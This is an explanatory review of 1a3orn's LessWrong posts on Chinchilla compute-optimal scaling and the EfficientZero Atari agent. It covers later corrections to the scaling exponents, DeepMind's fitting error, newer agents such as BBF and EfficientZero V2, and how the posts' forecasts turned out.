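Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced OpenAI's result and then corrected one thing at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, with models from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two sets of web text. Their target was an exponent of 0.88, OpenAI's raw measurement for model size. (The published 0.73 includes a later correction for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates.)

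| Setup | Exponent for model size, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for model size, RefinedWeb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to OpenAI's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also count the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The largest change comes from counting the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI had left this layer out of both model size and compute, although it makes up most of a small model and little of a large one. The smallest model in the experiment has 5.2 million parameters with the last layer and 0.33 million without it, while the largest has 902 million with it and 826 million without it. Between these two models, the full parameter count grows 174-fold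 and OpenAI's count grows about 2,500-fold. That difference alone makes the best model size seem to grow much too fast as compute increases.

The next problem was the warmup, the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. OpenAI's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. That was about as long as an optimal run for a small model, or longer, so small models needed extra text just to get past it. OpenAI's batches were also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred updates in an optimal run.

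On 1a3orn's account, matching the learning-rate decay to each run should have mattered most, but it moved the exponent by only 0.03, less than a tenth of the total change. The last row of the table reaches DeepMind's result with a constant learning rate. Decay probably mattered so little because no optimal run at this scale went beyond 10 billion tokens, by which point OpenAI's schedule has lowered the rate by less than 1.5%. The lack of decay handicapped all the relevant runs in the same way, so it had little effect on which model size came out best.

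Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They started from DeepMind's loss formula and asked what OpenAI would have measured if the formula were true. OpenAI's models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. When Pearce and Song simulated models in this range and counted parameters as OpenAI had, they got an exponent of 0.74 with DeepMind's constants, or 0.78 with a corrected set. Both are close to OpenAI's 0.73, even though DeepMind's formula implies roughly equal scaling.

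They checked this by training five tiny models. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Replacing OpenAI's single decay schedule with DeepMind's several schedules raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, though by DeepMind's explanation it should have fallen.

Both groups find that the decay schedule was not the main cause, but they partly disagree about what was. Pearce and Song attribute it mainly to how parameters were counted and to the small scale of the models, while Porian and colleagues also give substantial weight to warmup and tuning. Porian and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence because it was larger. Pearce and Song's biggest trained model had under 5 million parameters.

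1a3orn's explanation was therefore mostly wrong, although 1a3orn had fairly reported the only explanation published at the time. Porian and colleagues cite the post as an example of how people had understood DeepMind. DeepMind's phrase "learning rate schedule" could include the warmup, which did matter, but 1a3orn wrote specifically about annealing, meaning the decay. The post also omits a second difference that DeepMind pointed to: many of OpenAI's models had under 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had over 500 million. DeepMind was thinking of the bend in the relation between compute and loss, but OpenAI's way of counting is also least accurate for small models.

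### The fault in DeepMind's third method

DeepMind's paper also had an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tried to replicate the paper's third method in *Chinchilla Scaling*. DeepMind hadn't released its data, so they recovered data for about 240 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts.

The published formula fitted these runs badly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20. The range given for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also far too narrow. Such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

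One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed the cause. The team's fitting program averaged the errors over all runs when it should have added them up. The numbers it was minimizing were then so small that it stopped before reaching the best fit. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published formula made the fit worse still. The corrected formula is

$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

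The exponents are now almost equal, so model size should grow as $C^{0.51}$, with a standard error of about 0.02. At Gopher's budget, the formula gives an optimum of about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, nearly the same as Chinchilla. It also shows where Gopher lost ground:

| Model | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited training | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
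| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.031 relative to Gopher's, but its extra training text lowers it by 0.057, leaving it 0.026 lower overall. Training Gopher on another 50 billion tokens, enough to equalize compute by the 6ND count, would have lowered its loss by about 0.007, a little over a quarter of that gap.

The error did not affect 1a3orn's explanation of the law, which uses the second method. It did weaken the post's aside that at large scale it may be best to increase data faster than model size. DeepMind had used the bend in its results to explain why the third method favoured smaller models, but the correction removes that disagreement between the methods. The error affected other work more, because many researchers had used the formula to predict the loss for different combinations of size and data. Besiroglu and colleagues list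 several studies that relied on the faulty constants, including some of Epoch AI's own.

### How well equal scaling has held up

The equal exponents have held up in every re-examination so far. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's list of models don't match the architectures printed beside them. The standard formula gives a different count for all 50 models, with an average difference of 7.4% and a maximum of 15.2%. They refitted the law with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. They also distorted the counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same number left the ratio steady as compute grew, but adding the same amount to every count made it drift. OpenAI's omission of the embeddings resembles the second distortion,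 since it removes a large share of a small model's parameters and almost none of a big one's.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reported exponents of 0.51 for model size and 0.49 for data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that a neural network fits DeepMind's losses better than the three-term formula does, but implies much the same optimal split.

These three studies reuse DeepMind's runs, so they can reveal mistakes in the analysis but can't show that other models and texts would behave the same way. The best independent evidence is the experiment by Porian and colleagues, which found exponents of 0.50 and 0.52 on two other datasets, though at a much smaller scale. The type of text may affect the exponent. DeepMind got 0.53 for model size on computer code, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek got 0.578 on OpenWebText2. Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's figure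 is too high because its runs repeated some of the text.

In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) also criticise the method that 1a3orn chose to present, tracing systematic errors to its parabolas. A parabola is symmetric, but a real loss curve may be steeper on one side, and the sizes a team tests may not be centred on the minimum. The first problem should be small for DeepMind's own data, because exponents as close as 0.348 and 0.366 make the curves nearly symmetric. *Skaling* (2026) offers an alternative to the three-term formula, combining its separate exponents with the way OpenAI's 2020 formula linked size and data. On one large set of runs, this cut the error in predicting the loss of larger models by about two thirds.

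The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the exponents. *Neural Scaling Universality* gets about 36 from the same DeepMind runs, using a formula whose exponents it fixes in advance. But the difference has little effect on the loss, because the loss curve is very flat near its minimum. By Epoch AI's corrected formula, training at 36 tokens per parameter on Gopher's budget would put the loss only about 0.001 above the minimum, compared with about 0.019 for a model of Gopher's size.

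## What the posts predicted, what happened and how readers responded

1a3orn ended *EfficientZero* with several forecasts, the boldest being that other researchers would soon beat the agent. 1a3orn expected sample efficiency to improve by at least 25% after about six months (around mid-2022) and at least 100% after about twenty-four months (around the end of 2023), "in private if not in public". 1a3orn thought researchers had enough ideas and computing power, and that the main bottleneck was the engineering talent to run experiments quickly. A lack of interest may also have been holding back progress, since it is so easy to give an agent billions of frames instead.

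In early 2023, 1a3orn graded the forecasts for LessWrong's 2021 Review, in which users look back at that year's posts. 1a3orn graded this one "This was wrong". The forecast period had not ended, but EfficientZero still held the record on Atari 100k, so the predicted early 25% gain had not happened.

### Later Atari agents

In May 2023, *Bigger, Better, Faster* by Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues introduced BBF, a model-free agent that does no planning. Its interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of the scores, is just above the human level and about the same as EfficientZero's, and it needs at most a quarter of the running time. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks a larger network as BBF's most important ingredient, followed by more training updates per step of play, and then by regularly moving the network's weights partway back to random values. The self-predictive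 loss that EfficientZero took from SPR ranks only sixth.

EfficientZero's successor, *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), came out in March 2024, a few months after the window closed. It returned to the problem of learning from old play. Even with its off-policy correction, the original agent still uses some rewards from an older, weaker policy. The new version can instead estimate a position's value entirely from imagined moves, using its current networks.

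| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientZero (2021, revised) | 194% | 109% |
| BBF (2023) | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 243% | 129% |

Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, built an agent called MeanQ-BBF that averages the value estimates of five BBF networks. It had an IQM of 0.96, against 0.84 for a single BBF, and used about eight times as much compute. Both scores are below BBF's published result because the team had only enough compute for two training updates per step of play, while BBF's best version uses eight. Widening a single BBF network to a similar total size lowered the score to 0.72.

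EfficientZero V2's mean score after 100,000 steps is 25% above the original's, but that figure can't be compared directly with the gain 1a3orn predicted, which was in sample efficiency. Suppose an agent scores 110% after 100,000 steps and gains 30 percentage points each time its playing time doubles, so that it scores 140% after 200,000. A new agent that needs half as many steps to reach any given score would score 140% after 100,000. Its sample efficiency would be 100% higher, but its score would be only 27% higher. The difference in score would be smaller on a flatter learning curve, and it could be zero in Pong, where the maximum score is 21.

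The direct test is to count the steps each agent needs to reach a given score. Schwarzer and colleagues did this for a human-level IQM. BBF needed a fifth as many steps as SR-SPR, an improved version of SPR, and at most a sixteenth as many as DQN, DeepMind's original Atari agent. But BBF and EfficientZero both end their 100,000 steps only just above the human level, so neither clearly leads on this measure. The public record through 2023 therefore contains no sign of the 100% gain, and 1a3orn's harsh grade was right. Nobody outside the laboratories can check the "in private" part. EfficientZero V2 may have come closer, but its final scores alone can't show by how much.

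### Broader tasks and easy improvements

1a3orn also expected research to move within one to four years from single Atari games to sample efficiency across many tasks. The argument was that Atari would run out of room. EfficientZero needed very roughly 500 times less play than DQN had six years earlier. Another 500-fold gain would mean learning a game in under thirty seconds, which is hardly enough time to find out the rules. (The 500-fold figure exaggerates the trend, because DQN's designers had not tuned it for scarce data.)

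1a3orn graded this forecast correct, while admitting that it "wasn't too hard". The evidence included DreamerV3, a DeepMind agent that did well on Atari 100k and collected diamonds in Minecraft, and Gato, a single DeepMind network that performs many tasks. EfficientZero V2 also fits the forecast, since it handles robot control in addition to Atari and beats DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks.

Most of this work is multi-task only in a weak sense. DreamerV3 and EfficientZero V2 use one method on many tasks, but train a new agent from scratch for each. Ankesh Anand, the SPR researcher who commented on the post, guessed more specifically that more agents would start from large pretrained models and need only a little training on the task. By 2025 the leading laboratories were doing large-scale reinforcement learning on pretrained language models, though with far more training than he had guessed.

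1a3orn's last conclusion was that reinforcement learning had plenty of room for improvement without major conceptual breakthroughs. 1a3orn reasoned that since a single paper had found three useful changes, none of them a big leap, such changes were probably not rare. In the review, 1a3orn called the grade for this conclusion "inevitably subjective" but thought the evidence still supported it. BBF is better evidence than anything available then. Its designers mostly combined published techniques and in two years brought model-free agents from well below the human level to just above it. Researchers found plenty of easy improvements, as 1a3orn expected, but by the end of 2023 these had brought a second family of agents level with EfficientZero without raising the record much.

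### Did language models stop growing?

In the Chinchilla post, 1a3orn also predicted that "we've seen the largest LM's we're likely to see", at least until computing became ten times cheaper and Google decided to spend ten times as much. By DeepMind's estimates, a model with 520 billion parameters made sense only with 60 times the compute used for Gopher, and one with a trillion parameters only with more than 200 times that compute.

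The claim was proved wrong within days, when in April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters. It was slightly larger than Megatron-Turing NLG, which had been the largest dense model until then.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute relative to Gopher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM (April 2022) | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 4.4× |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 66× |
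| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion, 32 billion active | 15.5 trillion | 5.2× |

Google trained PaLM before DeepMind's rule was public, so PaLM isn't evidence against the rule. The rule recommends about 140 billion parameters for PaLM's compute. Nardo (2022) estimated in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* that Google spent about $12 million on PaLM and wasted $9 million of it by splitting the compute badly between model size and data. DeepMind's published formula gives roughly the same figure for the waste, but Epoch AI's corrected version gives about $5 million.

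Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the best test of 1a3orn's reasoning. Meta trained it with 66 times Gopher's compute, which was above the 60-fold threshold, so by DeepMind's estimates Meta could have justified a model of about 545 billion parameters. Meta's own scaling experiments put the best size at 402 billion, and it built a model of almost exactly that size. Meta had therefore chosen a smaller dense model than PaLM more than two years after the Chinchilla post.

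The claim is harder to apply to mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them on any one token, so training it took about as much compute as training PaLM. DeepMind fitted its main law to dense models, and 1a3orn presumably meant dense models too, since Google had already built a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021. The leading American companies no longer publish the sizes of their models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, one of the largest, was rumoured in 2026 to have about ten trillion parameters.

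The word "likely" made the claim a forecast of what companies would do, as well as a calculation of the best use of compute. The calculation has held up well for dense models, but the forecast also depended on every company knowing the new rule, following it and continuing to build dense models. The first condition failed almost immediately, with PaLM. OpenAI's older rule had also been a poor guide to what companies did. Nardo examined 45 language models from 2018 to 2022 and found that they followed a path between OpenAI's rule and DeepMind's.

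### Cheaper models

1a3orn predicted more cautiously that services such as GPT-3 would become cheaper to provide. A smaller model needs less computing per token, so the cost of running a model of the same quality should fall "by at least 3x". Chinchilla performs better than Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, so in that case the cost falls about fourfold.

Prices fell, as predicted. In September 2022 OpenAI cut the price of its largest GPT-3 model from 6 cents to 2 cents per thousand tokens, and in March 2023 it offered a newer model for 0.2 cents. Better hardware, better software and competition also lower prices, so it's impossible to tell from these cuts how much Chinchilla contributed.

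The savings can go further than 1a3orn suggested, because DeepMind's rule minimizes only the cost of training. If people use the model to process $T$ tokens after training, the total is about

$$C_{\text{total}} \approx 6ND + 2NT$$

By Epoch AI's corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss by training on 3.65 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training would take 30% more compute, but processing each token afterwards would take half as much, so the smaller model would use less compute overall after processing about 2.6 trillion tokens. GPT-3 was producing about 4.5 billion words a day in early 2021. At that rate, a model would reach 2.6 trillion tokens in a little over a year.

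Besiroglu and colleagues therefore note that it is usually better to train a smaller model for longer if many people will use it. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* (2023) describes the industry moving in this direction. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, is an extreme example. Meta trained its 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with the roughly 20 that DeepMind recommends. Training it took slightly more compute than training Chinchilla.

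A company could also train a larger model and shrink it afterwards, by storing its parameters less precisely (quantization) or by training a small model to imitate it (distillation). If shrinking loses little quality, the result may be better than a small model trained for a very long time. Either way, the model people use is cheaper to run, so 1a3orn's prediction doesn't depend on which method works better.

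### Data or engineering?

1a3orn ends the Chinchilla post by suggesting that the new rule makes engineers' work easier, because gathering more good data would be "(I think) far easier" than splitting the training of ever larger models across thousands of machines.

In July 2022 another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, published *chinchilla's wild implications*, a much gloomier reading of the same paper, which argued that data would soon be the bottleneck. In DeepMind's published formula, limited training text added much more to the loss than limited model size did. The formula implied that an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would do slightly worse than Chinchilla (a loss of 1.941 against 1.937). But that result depended on the fault in DeepMind's fit. With Epoch AI's corrected constants, the infinite model's loss is about 0.02 lower than Chinchilla's. More data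 still helps a great deal, but the case that data is the overriding limit is weaker than it looked in 2022.

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* cited nostalgebraist's argument and projected that language models would use up the stock of high-quality text around 2024 (90% range 2023 to 2025) and low-quality text in the 2030s. Nardo assumed a ceiling of 3.2 trillion tokens, which models following DeepMind's rule would reach in December 2023.

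The shortage did not arrive on that schedule. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3.1 on nearly five times as much data as Nardo's ceiling, and Epoch AI moved its own projected date for the shortage to between 2026 and 2032. Filtered web pages were more useful than the 2022 projections assumed. Laboratories can also repeat data, and up to about four passes over the same text work almost as well as new text.

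For the first two years, then, 1a3orn's optimism about data was closer to the truth than nostalgebraist's alarm. But the engineering did not get easier. The new rule lets a laboratory train a smaller model for a given amount of compute, but laboratories also used more compute, so they needed more machines as well as far more data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 processors at once, and in one 54-day period the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times.

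### Readers and a reimplementation

LessWrong's moderators curated the EfficientZero post, picking it out for the whole site to read. The moderator who announced this liked that the post's sections made it easy to skip familiar material. The post came 39th of the 149 posts in *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, with 238 people voting. *Prizes for the 2021 Review* gave it an honorable mention and $100.

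1a3orn's EfficientZero article also led one reader to build a version of the agent. *Remaking EfficientZero (as best I can)*, from July 2022, credits the article as its inspiration and recommends that newcomers read it first. The programmer still needed the original papers, DeepMind's pseudocode and two existing programs. The agent learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard beginner's task, but struggled to learn much on Atari. The programmer had only a laptop and a free online service for testing, and couldn't tell whether the code had a mistake or just needed more time.

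### Does EfficientZero learn as efficiently as a person?

Since 2021, readers have argued about how to interpret 1a3orn's claim that EfficientZero seems to exceed human sample efficiency on the Atari games it was tested on. Many people see deep learning's need for large amounts of data as a sign that it lacks something brains have.

A LessWrong post of 1 June 2026, which links to 1a3orn's tutorial, argued that most of the gap disappears under a fair comparison. Like 1a3orn, its author stressed the years of experience that people bring to a new task. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues disguised familiar visual cues, such as ladders and spikes, in a simple platform game. Players then needed over 20 minutes to finish it, up from under two. The post also cited EfficientZero V2 as evidence that an agent can learn from little real play if it plans with a learned model and reuses old experience.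 The author expected most further gains in sample efficiency to require more computing.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, objected in the comments to the use of EfficientZero. He gave the example of AlphaZero, which trained on 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that it needed only 100 games with a real simulator and could play the rest internally, Byrnes would find that interesting, but would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. He added that a person who replays a memory or plays chess in their head is mostly not attending to the outside world, so for humans, imagined practice replaces real experience rather than adding to it.

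EfficientZero does much of its practice in imagined moves. Each of its 120,000 training steps uses 256 stored positions, and it runs new searches of 50 simulations for nearly all of them. Even at one search per position, that comes to about 1.5 billion imagined moves, which would take more than three years to play at the game's normal speed of 15 moves per second. The searches repeatedly cover the same two hours of play, so they are worth much less than three years of new games, but no human player does a comparable amount of imagined practice in an afternoon.

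Which count is right depends on the purpose. A robot whose mistakes break things needs to limit its real experience more than its imagined moves, so Atari 100k measures the right thing for it. Byrnes accepts this use of the term. For comparing how brains and machines learn, his count is better, and by that count EfficientZero is nowhere near human efficiency. 1a3orn's sentence is true in the benchmark's sense but gives little support to the broader claim that deep learning has caught up with the brain.

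Another commenter asked whether people might also run huge numbers of fast, unconscious simulations, which would make the comparison more even. Byrnes found that implausible but did not explain why in the thread. He and 1a3orn also disagreed about driving. Byrnes argued that no known general method could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours, as a teenager can. 1a3orn agreed that some ideas are still missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2 could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving.
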